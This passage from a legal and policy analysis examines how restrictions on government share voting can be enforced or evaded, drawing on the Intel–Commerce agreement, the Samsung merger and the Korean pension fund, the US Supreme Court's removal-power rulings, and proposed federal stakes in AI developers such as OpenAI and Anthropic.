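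The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*). WLF (2017), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, had urged it to take the case, complaining that the appeal ruling kept shareholders with claims of more than $25 billion out of court. The objection has force, because the only party the court would hear had chosen not to appear. But if every shareholder could sue over harm to the company, the government might face thousands of suits over the same loss.

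Although the case was not about a voting restriction, the judges' reasoning would make it hard for an Intel shareholder to recover money if Commerce broke its promise to Intel. Section 5.9 of the agreement makes this harder still by denying almost all rights and remedies under the agreement to anyone but Intel and Commerce. A shareholder who lost a close vote might do better by arguing that the illegal votes overrode their own, which is a more direct injury than a fall in the company's value.

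### Suing on the company's behalf

A shareholder can sometimes bring the company's own claim in a derivative suit. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. In his derivative suit over the Intel deal, Richard Paisner argues that asking would have been futile because the directors were too afraid of the administration to judge the matter independently.

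Paisner filed the suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery on March 5, 2026. Five weeks later the Commerce Department moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), a step Kahan and Rock had said the government could take. The docket, Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists the case as a review of an agency's decision. Intel has asked the judge to dismiss the case, and Stan reported that a hearing was set for December 10.

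In his complaint, Paisner uses the voting agreement as evidence against the directors. He argues that they could have issued non-voting stock but instead "grabbed the voting power" for themselves. He also contends that no law authorized the government to acquire the shares, and he wants the court to cancel them, which would also end the voting restriction.

A partial victory for shareholders could leave the government freer to vote its shares. Under the agreement, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest generally stays in force and the parties negotiate a replacement. If the judge upheld the issuance of the shares but found that the directors had no right to secure the government's votes for themselves, Commerce might hold the same shares with no limit on how it voted them, at least until the parties agreed on a new limit. Shareholders who dislike a vote-with-the-board agreement would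 be wise to ask for a substitute, such as echo voting, as well as the removal of the voting requirement.

### Why the company may keep quiet

Intel's experience in August 2025 suggests how a company might think about suing its own government. According to internal documents that Stan described, a Commerce lawyer told Intel that rejecting the share deal would have consequences he could not predict, and advised it to consider the value of the administration's support, for instance in dealings with customers. According to the minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive as they stood, but it approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers deny that the board gave in to extortion. They say it negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

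The same considerations would apply to a suit over votes. Suppose a company has an even chance of winning $100 million in damages, but suing would also create a 10 percent risk of losing federal orders worth $2 billion. On average, the suit would gain $50 million and cost $200 million, so directors acting honestly in the company's interest would not sue. Contractual rights against the government are therefore worth less to a company that does more business with it.

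Companies sometimes resist the government. Four large law firms sued in 2025 over executive orders against them and won in the trial courts. Paisner alleges that Skadden, the law firm that advised Intel on the deal, instead promised the administration $100 million of free legal work in March of that year. But the four firms that sued were fighting orders that threatened their whole business, so they had more to gain than a company that objects to a single vote.

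A company can also release the government from its promise. Under Intel's agreement, a waiver must be in writing, be signed by an authorized officer and expressly name the provision it covers. Failing to enforce a right does not waive it, so if Intel ignored one improper vote, it could still object to the next. These terms guard against an accidental waiver but not a deliberate one. A better contract would require the directors to get approval from a majority of the private shareholders before waiving the restriction.

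Giving rights to a party that depends less on the government also helps. Under the General Motors agreement, the other signatories, Canada and the union health care trust, had such rights. In a new agreement, a large pension fund or a trustee for the private shareholders could hold them. The contract would have to state the remedy, and in the United States the fund or trustee would still face the limits on suits against the federal government.

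### Legislators and auditors

A legislature can act without standing to sue. Congress can question the Commerce Secretary about a vote, refuse money for new share purchases or pass a stricter law. These steps do not cancel a vote already cast, and a majority that supports the president is unlikely to take them. Individual members are unlikely to succeed in enforcing the law through the courts, because federal judges rarely accept that a lawmaker is personally injured when an agency breaks a statute.

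An auditor can find out how a department voted, which company filings usually do not show. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could compare each ballot with the restriction that applied to it and publish the results. It could not overturn a board election, but a shareholder or losing candidate who wanted to sue would have evidence. Officials who expected an audit might also be more careful.

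Auditing works best when the rule is precise. An auditor can check with arithmetic whether a department's votes matched a 60 to 40 split. But Commerce can vote freely on a proposal that would materially harm Intel's relationship with the government. Whether a proposal would do that is a matter of judgment, and an auditor could do little more than disagree with the department.

### The European Union's outside enforcer

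In the EU, the European Commission, which is independent of national governments, can take them to court. It first sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion that explains the alleged breach. If the government does not comply, the Commission can bring the case before the Court of Justice, as it did over the voting limits in Italy and Spain. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission can return to court and ask for financial penalties. Private parties can also rely on EU law in national courts. Consumer groups and small shareholders did so in Italy, starting the case about Milan's power to appoint AEM's directors.

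This procedure is so slow that a government could win several director elections before the court rules. The judgment against Italy came four years after the country introduced its cap, and the one against Spain came more than eight years after the original law.

The Commission also enforces EU law rather than governments' promises. It challenged Italy and Spain because they had restricted other investors' votes. If the French state had exceeded its agreed voting cap at Renault, the company would have had a contractual claim, but the Commission would have had no obvious reason to intervene.

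Rescue aid is an exception because the European Commission must normally approve it in advance and can make approval conditional on the government's commitments. If a government disregards a condition, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice without the usual preliminary steps. A government's promise not to vote its shares would therefore be much easier to enforce if the Commission made it a condition of approval. The United States has no comparable body above the federal government.

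### How each kind of restriction ends

A government can try to remove a restriction rather than break it. How easy this is depends on where the restriction is written.

| Source of the restriction | Whose agreement is needed to lift it | What happens to a vote cast in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature's | It counts unless a court sets it aside |
| Share terms | Normally the directors' and a majority of the voting shares' | The inspectors do not count it |
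| Contract | The other signatories', although a protected company may waive it alone | It usually counts, and the company may sue |
| Declared policy | Nobody's outside the government | It counts |

Repealing an American statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. A president's allies can make repeal easier by adding it to a large spending bill that members are reluctant to reject. Imposing a new restriction is hard once the government owns the shares, because the president can veto the bill and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress therefore has the most power to set voting terms when the executive still needs it to authorize the purchase or provide the money.

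A voting restriction in the terms of a government's shares can be removed by amending the company's charter, so it matters whether the government can vote on the amendment. Suppose the government owns 30 of a company's 100 shares. If its shares have no votes, an amendment to give them votes normally needs more than half of the other 70. If its shares lack votes only in elections of directors, the government can cast its 30 votes for the amendment, which then needs just over 20 of the other 70, or about 29 percent. A limited restriction should therefore also bar the government from voting on changes to that restriction.

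Contracts can end through amendment, waiver or a finding that they were never valid. Intel warned in its August 2025 filing that any branch of the federal government might later decide the deal was unauthorized or void. It added that the agreement bound only the Commerce Department, and that no other agency had promised not to challenge it.

A government can announce that it is ending a declared voting policy, or an official can simply vote differently, in which case other shareholders might learn of the change only from the result. A legislature unwilling to restrict the government's votes could still require it to publish any change of policy, along with the votes it intends to cast, a month before the meeting, so that other shareholders have time to organize opposition.

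## How heads of government influence companies despite a voting restriction

A president or prime minister can often influence a company without removing the restriction on how the government votes its shares. One way is to control the people who cast the votes, as South Korea's president did in 2015 when the national pension fund held the deciding votes on a Samsung merger. The other is to use powers that don't depend on shares, such as government orders, licenses and public demands. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made it easier for US presidents to control the people who cast the votes by ruling that Congress could not protect the heads of a major independent agency from dismissal.

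### The Samsung merger

In May 2015 two companies in the Samsung group announced a merger. Cheil Industries would absorb Samsung C&T, whose shareholders would get about 0.35 Cheil shares for each share they held. The merger would help Lee Jae-yong, the son of Samsung's ailing chairman, take control of the group. Elliott, an American hedge fund that held 7.12 percent of Samsung C&T by the time shareholders voted, opposed the terms because it thought they undervalued the company.

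South Korea's public pension fund owned 11.94 percent of Samsung C&T and 4.61 percent of Cheil. The National Pension Service, which manages the fund, had several safeguards against political interference. Foxton (2026), in *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP*, an English High Court judgment, describes them in detail:

- The service was a legal entity separate from the government, and the president's statutory power to cancel the orders of government agencies did not cover it.
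- By law, it had to vote in good faith in the fund's interest.
- Its guidelines required it to vote against a merger that was likely to reduce shareholder value.
- Its internal Investment Committee decided most votes, but difficult ones were supposed to go to a separate panel, the Experts Voting Committee.

However, the president could appoint and dismiss the service's chief executive, and the health minister appointed its directors.

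On June 29, President Park Geun-hye told senior aides to "take good care of the NPS voting rights". Foxton found that this was an order to get the merger approved. The aides passed it to the health ministry. The next day, ministry officials told Hong Wan-seon, the National Pension Service's chief investment officer, that the Investment Committee should decide the vote and support the merger. They also told the service's representatives not to mention the minister.

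The ministry wanted to avoid the expert panel because the panel had just rejected a similar merger at another conglomerate, SK. Officials tried to predict each member's vote and expected four in favor, four against and one abstention. The service's staff repeatedly argued that the panel should decide, but the ministry insisted that the Investment Committee do so.

The terms of the merger were harder to defend. On June 30 the service's researchers estimated that a fair exchange would be 0.64 Cheil shares for each Samsung C&T share, but the actual terms gave Samsung C&T's shareholders 45 percent less. After Hong pressed for a more favorable report, the researchers lowered their estimate to 0.46. The actual terms were still 24 percent below that.

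To make up the difference, the head of research asked a colleague to find about 2 trillion won in gains from combining the two businesses. The pension service's internal audit later found that staff had produced this figure in four hours by raising assumed sales growth in 5 percent steps until the total was high enough.

Hong spoke to four members of the Investment Committee before it met on July 10 and encouraged them to view the merger favorably. Eight of its twelve members then voted to use the Samsung C&T stake in favor of the merger. The decision would have gone to the expert panel if fewer than seven had voted in favor, so two members could have changed the outcome. Elliott Associates' *Claimant's Submission on Remitted Issue* (2026) quotes the arbitrators' finding that several members later testified they would probably have voted against the merger if they had known that the 2 trillion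 won figure was invented.

The chair of the expert panel called the failure to consult it "extremely inappropriate" and planned to convene a meeting anyway. The health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, had an official contact the members to talk them out of meeting, and telephoned one of them himself.

Samsung C&T's shareholders approved the merger on July 17 with 69.53 percent of the vote, above the required two-thirds. If the pension fund had not voted and everyone else had voted the same way, support would have been at most 65.4 percent, and the merger would have failed. It would also have failed if the fund had split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. A rule requiring the fund to do either would therefore have blocked the president's order, because no official would have had a choice to make.

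### Convictions and compensation

In June 2017 a Seoul court sentenced Moon and Hong to two and a half years in prison each. It found that Moon had pressured Hong to get the merger approved, and that Hong had breached his duties by ordering a false estimate of the merger's benefits and soliciting committee members' votes. An appeals court largely upheld these findings that November.

Park lost office in March 2017, and Korean courts later convicted her of abuse of power and of bribery, finding that she had taken bribes from Samsung in connection with Lee's succession. It is less clear whether Samsung paid for her help with this vote. One court treated the request for help with the succession as separate from any request about the merger, and Foxton decided that he did not need to settle the question. Lee also went to prison for bribery, but the courts acquitted him in a separate case about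 the merger.

The merger stood despite the convictions. A Seoul court refused to annul it in October 2017, finding that its purpose was not improper and its terms were not "manifestly unfair". In 2022 the same court dismissed a damages claim by former Samsung C&T shareholders, partly because it could not establish that Hong had affected how the committee members voted.

American investors could also bring claims against the Korean government before international arbitrators, under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States. The hedge fund Mason, which had also owned Samsung C&T shares, won its case in April 2024. The arbitrators concluded that, without the government's interference, the expert panel would have decided the vote and rejected the merger. South Korea tried to overturn the award in Singapore, lost, and paid Mason $54 million, according to Hedgeweek's *South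 Korea pays 54m to hedge fund Mason Capital*.

Elliott's case lasted longer. In 2023 its arbitrators ordered South Korea to pay damages, later corrected to $48.5 million, partly because they regarded the pension service as part of the state. South Korea challenged the award in London, the arbitration's legal seat. In February 2026 Foxton ruled that the pension service was not an organ of the state. He asked the arbitrators to decide whether the conduct of the president's office and the health ministry was enough by itself to make the government liable for Elliott's loss.

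South Korea's Ministry of Justice presented its win in the English court as recognition of the pension fund's independence (*Korea Prevails in Section 67 Challenge at the English Court*, 2026). But on September 30 the same three arbitrators again ordered the government to pay the same damages (Choi, *Korea loses Elliott arbitration again over Samsung merger*, 2026). According to Elliott, they found that the pension fund would have opposed the merger if the government had not unlawfully intervened. Elliott put the total at about $113 million with interest and costs. On October 28 the government said it would accept the ruling (The Korea Times, *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case*, 2026).

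### Why the safeguards failed

The most important weakness was that a vote went to the expert panel only when the Investment Committee found the decision difficult, so whoever controlled the committee could bypass the panel. A better rule would list the votes that must go to the panel, such as all mergers above a certain size, and would let the panel take up a case on its own initiative.

Even then, the panel might have given in, because officials expected a tie and had planned to lobby its members individually. A panel is harder to influence if its members don't depend on the government for their jobs or research money, but a president who needs only one more vote has a good chance of getting it.

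The duty to vote in the fund's interest did not stop the order either. It gave prosecutors grounds to charge Hong afterwards, and the prison sentences may discourage other officials from obeying such orders. But the trial came two years after the merger, when a court was unlikely to reverse it. Two advisory firms had recommended voting against the merger, but officials responded by collecting earlier cases in which the service had ignored such advice.

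The service's staff followed its rules by questioning the merger's terms, asking for the panel and objecting when the ministry refused. But they could not take the dispute to anyone outside the chain of command under the president.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

One remedy is to protect the people who vote the shares from dismissal. For most of the past century, Congress could do this for the heads of some agencies by allowing the president to remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

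In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he said only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use any of that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them at will. The FTC issues binding regulations, rules on alleged violations and sues companies, all of which the majority regarded as uses of executive power. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887.

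The Court made an exception for the central bank on the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against letting him remove her while her lawsuit continued. It held that "cause" for removing a governor means unfitness for the job, and that the president cannot dismiss a governor just to appoint someone he prefers. A governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before being dismissed.

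The majority justified this exception mainly by history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, operated independently of the president because the country's founders feared political manipulation of money. The Court saw the Federal Reserve as part of that tradition.

### An independent board to vote federal shares

If Congress created a five-member board to vote the government's shares and let the president dismiss members only for cause, the president could probably, after *Slaughter*, still dismiss a member who refused to vote as instructed. A hint from the president might then be enough to influence the other members, since they would know what had happened to their colleague.

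The best argument for such a board is that voting shares is not executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to define executive power fully, but said that an agency exercises it when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A board that votes shares uses a right that any other shareholder has, and doesn't regulate or punish anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts also acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, although his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)).

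This argument would probably fail. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court struck down similar protection for the director of the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency had taken over both companies as their conservator, and one argument for the protection was that a conservator acts like a private party. The Court answered that the agency's authority as conservator came from a special federal statute. A board that Congress created to vote federal shares would also get its authority from such a statute.

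Congress could try to use the exception in *Cook* by giving the votes to the Federal Reserve. But the Court based that exception on monetary policy, which has little to do with choosing a chipmaker's directors. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble the early banks to keep its protection. Adding a portfolio of company shares would weaken the resemblance and might put its independence over interest rates at risk. The federal government owned a fifth of each early bank's stock, so the founding generation accepted that the state could own part of a company without the president running it. That history supports limits on the votes themselves more than job protection for the officials who cast them.

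Congress could also give the votes to a lower-ranking official whom a department head appoints. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect such "inferior officers" from dismissal, and some older rulings allow it. But inferior officers work under a superior's supervision, so a cabinet secretary who could not dismiss the official might still be able to direct the vote, and the president can dismiss the secretary.

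A private trustee might be more independent. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's controlling stake in AIG into a trust with three trustees, who voted the shares. A president has no general power to dismiss a private trustee. But if a trustee had lasting authority under federal law, a court might treat the position as a government office and apply *Slaughter* to it.

### Rules that survive a dismissal

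*Slaughter* limits Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, but officials must still follow the law. If a statute requires echo voting, a president can dismiss the official who obeys it, but the replacement must obey it too. Similarly, the president might now find it easier to replace the people who run the Thrift Savings Plan, but the law would still bar the new ones from voting the plan's shares.

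Procedural rules can also help. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, before an agency acts. For a five-member share-voting board, the statute could require four members for a quorum and four votes to depart from echo voting. Without a quorum, the board's staff would have to copy the other shareholders' votes.

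If the president dismissed two members, the remaining three could not act, and the government would have to vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. To control the votes, the president would need four cooperative members, and the Senate would have to confirm at least one replacement. This arrangement depends on the Senate being willing to refuse a nominee, so it would be much weaker if the president's allies controlled the Senate. The statute would also have to prohibit temporary appointments.

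This works because the other shareholders would decide ordinary votes if there were no quorum. Lacking a quorum usually stops an agency from doing its job, by contrast, which can suit a president who dislikes the agency.

### Intel's chief executive

On August 7, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED" and had to resign immediately. A Republican senator had recently questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. The federal government had not yet acquired shares under its agreement with Intel, so it had no votes with which to threaten the board.

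Tan did not resign. He met Trump at the White House on August 11, and Trump praised him afterwards. Eleven days later Intel agreed to issue the shares to the Commerce Department. Trump told reporters that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the United States $10 billion.

These events are public, but their cause is partly a matter of inference. Trump's remark suggests that he saw the stake as given in exchange for Tan keeping his job, and the Commerce lawyer's warning to Intel suggests the same. But the deal also brought Intel money on easier terms, so the directors might have accepted something similar without the attack on Tan. Even so, the attack very likely affected the talks.

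No voting restriction could have prevented the demand that Tan resign, and Intel's agreement requiring the government to vote with the board would not prevent another. The agreement would even protect directors who replaced Tan to please the White House.

### Stephen Hester at the Royal Bank of Scotland

Stephen Hester had run the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) since its rescue in 2008. In January 2012 he gave up a share bonus worth nearly £1 million after weeks of political criticism, much of it from the opposition Labour Party. The government had not used its votes to block the bonus.

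In June 2013 the bank announced that Hester would leave later that year. The board said it wanted a chief executive who could lead the bank through its return to private ownership and some years afterwards. Hester had been willing to stay for the sale itself. British newspapers reported that the Treasury, under George Osborne, had wanted a change, but the bank presented the decision as the board's own.

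Hester's departure and the board's explanation are documented, but the claim that the Treasury forced him out is a reasonable inference. The Treasury had enough votes to replace every director and was preparing to sell its shares, so the board had strong reasons to choose someone the Treasury liked. But the board might well have wanted a new leader for the bank's next phase anyway.

The source of the pressure differed in the two cases. RBS's directors had to consider the Treasury's votes, even though the Treasury never used them to remove Hester. If it had held non-voting stock, or had promised to vote as other shareholders did in board elections, the directors would have had less reason to fear disagreeing with it. At Intel, the pressure came from the government's powers other than its votes and from the president's ability to frighten investors and customers.

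### Routes that stay open

The table applies to a strict restriction, such as non-voting stock or a statute that requires echo voting on every matter. An agreement with exceptions would block fewer routes of influence.

| Route | Would a strict restriction close it? | What else might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing or replacing the official who votes | Yes | Criminal penalties for improper instructions |
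| Threatening to vote directors out | Yes | Rules that limit when directors can be removed |
| Pressing other public shareholders to vote a certain way | No, and echo voting multiplies their votes | Excluding public bodies' votes from the echo |
| Publicly demanding a resignation | No | The board's willingness to refuse |
| Giving or withholding government orders | No | Procurement law |
| Granting or refusing export licenses | No | Oversight by Congress |
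| Regulation and merger approval | No | Court review of agency decisions |

Of the last three routes, export licensing gives a US president particularly wide freedom. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In August 2025 the government got the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD to agree to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licenses, and it did not need shares in either company to do so.

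Procurement law offers a company more protection, but only in some cases. A supplier that loses a competition can challenge the award, but it has much weaker grounds for a challenge if an agency buys less or lets a contract run out. A regulator usually has to give reasons that a court can examine, but the company may win its case too late to complete a merger or launch a product.

Owning shares can make a government either more or less willing to use these powers. A government with 10 percent of a $200 billion company loses $4 billion on paper if it refuses a license and the share price falls by a fifth. This might make it hesitate, but probably not much, because the official who threatens the company rarely bears the loss. The stake also gives the government a financial reason to favor the company over competitors in contracts and regulation.

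One objection to voting restrictions is that they may push officials toward private pressure, which is harder to see than a vote. The Korean case gives this worry limited support, because officials used private pressure even though the pension service could vote freely. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring ministers and their staff to publish their contacts with companies in which the state owns shares, and with the bodies that vote those shares. Such a rule would have made it harder for the Korean officials to hide the minister's role, which they asked the pension service not to mention.

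## What each restriction would do to a state stake in an AI developer

An ordinary stake of 5 or 10 percent would give a president little power over the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic, because holders of special rights choose most or all of the directors. At a developer where every share has one vote, a 10 percent stake could decide a close contest for the board. A 50 percent stake in such a developer, the share Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own, would usually be enough to choose the whole board unless a restriction covered board elections.

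### The stakes under discussion

President Trump confirmed on June 5, 2026 that his administration was discussing stakes in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Later that month he said that such a stake would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the *Financial Times*).

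The voting terms of such stakes remain unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that nobody had released details of the White House discussions by July. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which he said would include internal and external reviews of the technology. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the details were not immediately available.

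Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have agreed to a federal stake by early December. Wu's November statement in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) that Washington had decided it wanted to own a piece of AI therefore overstates how far the talks had publicly gone.

The Congressional Research Service listed existing arrangements that a deal with an AI company might follow, including share purchases, loans, a cut of revenue and a golden share like the one the federal government took in U.S. Steel. A restriction on how the government votes ordinary shares would not affect a golden share's veto.

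### Half of every large AI company

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations.

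Each company would issue enough new shares to give the government half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing holder's percentage. For every share it later issued to others, it would have to issue one to the government. A company that gave the government too few shares would owe enough to bring the government's holding to 60 percent. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days.

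Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

A new body inside the Treasury Department, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast all the fund's votes. The president would nominate its seven commissioners for five-year terms from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years afterwards.

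Under the text, the Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four of the seven seats, and the Speaker of the House would supply those for the other three. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the two leaders would have to consult a committee's chair and its senior minority member for only five of the seats, and they could ignore the advice.

### How the commissioners could vote

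The Commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also have to consult the labor secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. The five goals are broad enough to justify almost any vote, and the bill doesn't rank them. It contains no voting cap, echo rule or list of reserved matters.

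The Commission would have to elect as many representatives to each board as its shares allowed. In an ordinary American board election, a shareholder who casts more than half the votes can fill every seat. Read literally, the bill could therefore require the Commission to fill entire boards. Sanders's office describes the more modest aim of blocking decisions that hurt the American people and pushing for policies that help them.

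Unlike other directors, who owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, these representatives would have to advance the Commission's goals, even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The bill would thus remove one of the few protections company law gives against a director who takes orders from the government.

A separate rule forbids the Commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, how they compete. This is a reasonable precaution, because an owner of half of every rival might prefer them to compete less. But it could make it harder for the public to slow AI down, as Sanders wants. Suppose the Commission elected directors at two rival developers, and those directors had promised the same six-month delay in releasing new models. A third company could argue that the votes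 had coordinated its rivals' conduct. If the Commission imposed the delay at only one developer, the other would probably take its customers.

The Commission would have to publish, at least once a quarter, how it had voted on each matter. Other shareholders might therefore learn about a decisive vote up to three months after the meeting. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of listed companies, publishes its votes five days before the meeting, so other shareholders can still respond.

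### If the president dismisses commissioners

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words protected members of the Federal Trade Commission until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill. The new Commission would have no stronger a claim to protection, because it would sit inside a cabinet department, manage property the government had obtained through a tax, and pursue goals Congress had set.

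A court that rejected the members' protection from dismissal would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest of the Act in force. The Commission would then keep its votes in every large developer, but the president could dismiss its members at will. Sanders wanted an independent body to cast these votes, and the bill has no fallback, such as echo voting, if the Commission loses its independence.

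The president could gain control of the Commission without replacing all its members. If it split four to three against the White House, dismissing two of the four would give the president's side a three-to-two majority. The bill sets no quorum and no minimum number of votes for a decision, so those three commissioners could probably cast half the votes in every company the fund owned. Requiring a quorum of six, with echo voting whenever there were fewer, would close this gap.

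Filling the empty seats would be harder, because the president would need names from the congressional lists and the Senate's consent. But leaders of his own party might supply suitable names. He could also argue that the Constitution lets him choose nominees and that Congress cannot confine him to a list. The law on temporary appointments excludes the boards of independent agencies, but the Commission would be part of the Treasury, so he might be able to use that law to appoint temporary members.

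The Congressional Research Service pointed out that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the share transfer itself. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Votes, money or no stake

Sanders argues that the public should have votes because a handful of executives now make decisions that affect everyone, with no democratic input. With those votes, the public could elect a director who would see test results and release plans before a model came out, while a regulator may not know what to ask for. But the public would benefit only if the people casting its votes acted in its interest and not the president's, and the bill's main safeguard for that probably would not survive in court.

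Other proposals call for only a share of the profits. The bill's findings quote OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's suggestion of a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. The bill presents both as support for its approach, but neither quotation endorses giving the government half of a company. A fund that exists only to pay citizens could hold non-voting stock, because it would not need votes.

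Even non-voting stock would change the government's incentives. If the fund held $7 trillion of AI shares and a new safety rule cut their value by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion. At a payout of 5 percent, citizens would receive $35 billion less each year. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any loss in their value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but voters who had come to rely on the payments would still notice the cut.

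Some critics, including DeHaven of the Cato Institute, oppose any government stake. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that government directors would probably use AI companies to advance other political aims. It also expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for regulations that keep out new competitors. Non-voting stock without board seats would largely address the first objection but do less about the second, because the government would still profit from protecting the companies it partly owned.

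Opponents of any state stake still have to explain how else the public should share in the gains or oversee the developers. Taxes and regulation can do both without giving the government a vote in a company. From Sanders's point of view, their drawback is that Congress has to pass each new rule, while a shareholder with enough votes can act at the next meeting.

### Who elects the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic

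OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and replace all the corporation's directors. A government that received 5 percent of the ordinary shares would therefore appoint no directors. It might still have a vote on a merger or on a charter change that harmed its class of shares.

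That arrangement could change. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might ask them to modify the terms if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. Investors would presumably want more say over the board, and if ordinary shares gained more power, a government that held them would gain it too.

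Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides the power over its board between two groups. In October 2026 it filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock in the filing, four of which matter here.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
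| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including directors whom the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

The trust has up to five members who, according to Anthropic, have no financial interest in the company that could sway them. They currently include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

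A government that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the votes on general matters, and one that bought half would have about 25 percent. Neither holding would be enough to elect a director as long as most of the founders agreed, because their one share outvotes all of Class A. The filing includes a warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

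Two events would make a state's Class A shares more useful. If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes of the founders' share are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a majority of the Class A votes decides. This is echo voting in reverse, since the controlling holder copies the small ones. A government with a tenth of the class would have 13 percent of the Class A votes if 75 percent of the other Class A shares voted. The founders' share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Ordinary shareholders would then presumably elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

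Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. A government with a large holding might be able to help them, but it could not overrule the trust alone.

Class N, which has no vote, would suit a government that wanted a financial stake without control. It has the same economic rights as Class A and converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. This conversion is close to the rule that Gilson and Milhaupt proposed for foreign states. Anthropic has put Class N shares worth about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, so a federal stake of the size Altman suggested could take the same form. The terms would have to treat all federal bodies as affiliates of one another, or one department could create voting shares by selling to another.

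### What the Sanders bill would do to special shares

These charters would protect the developers much less if Sanders's bill became law, because the government would receive half of every class of shares regardless of the charter. Anthropic has one Class F share and one Class T share, so it would apparently have to issue a second of each to the government.

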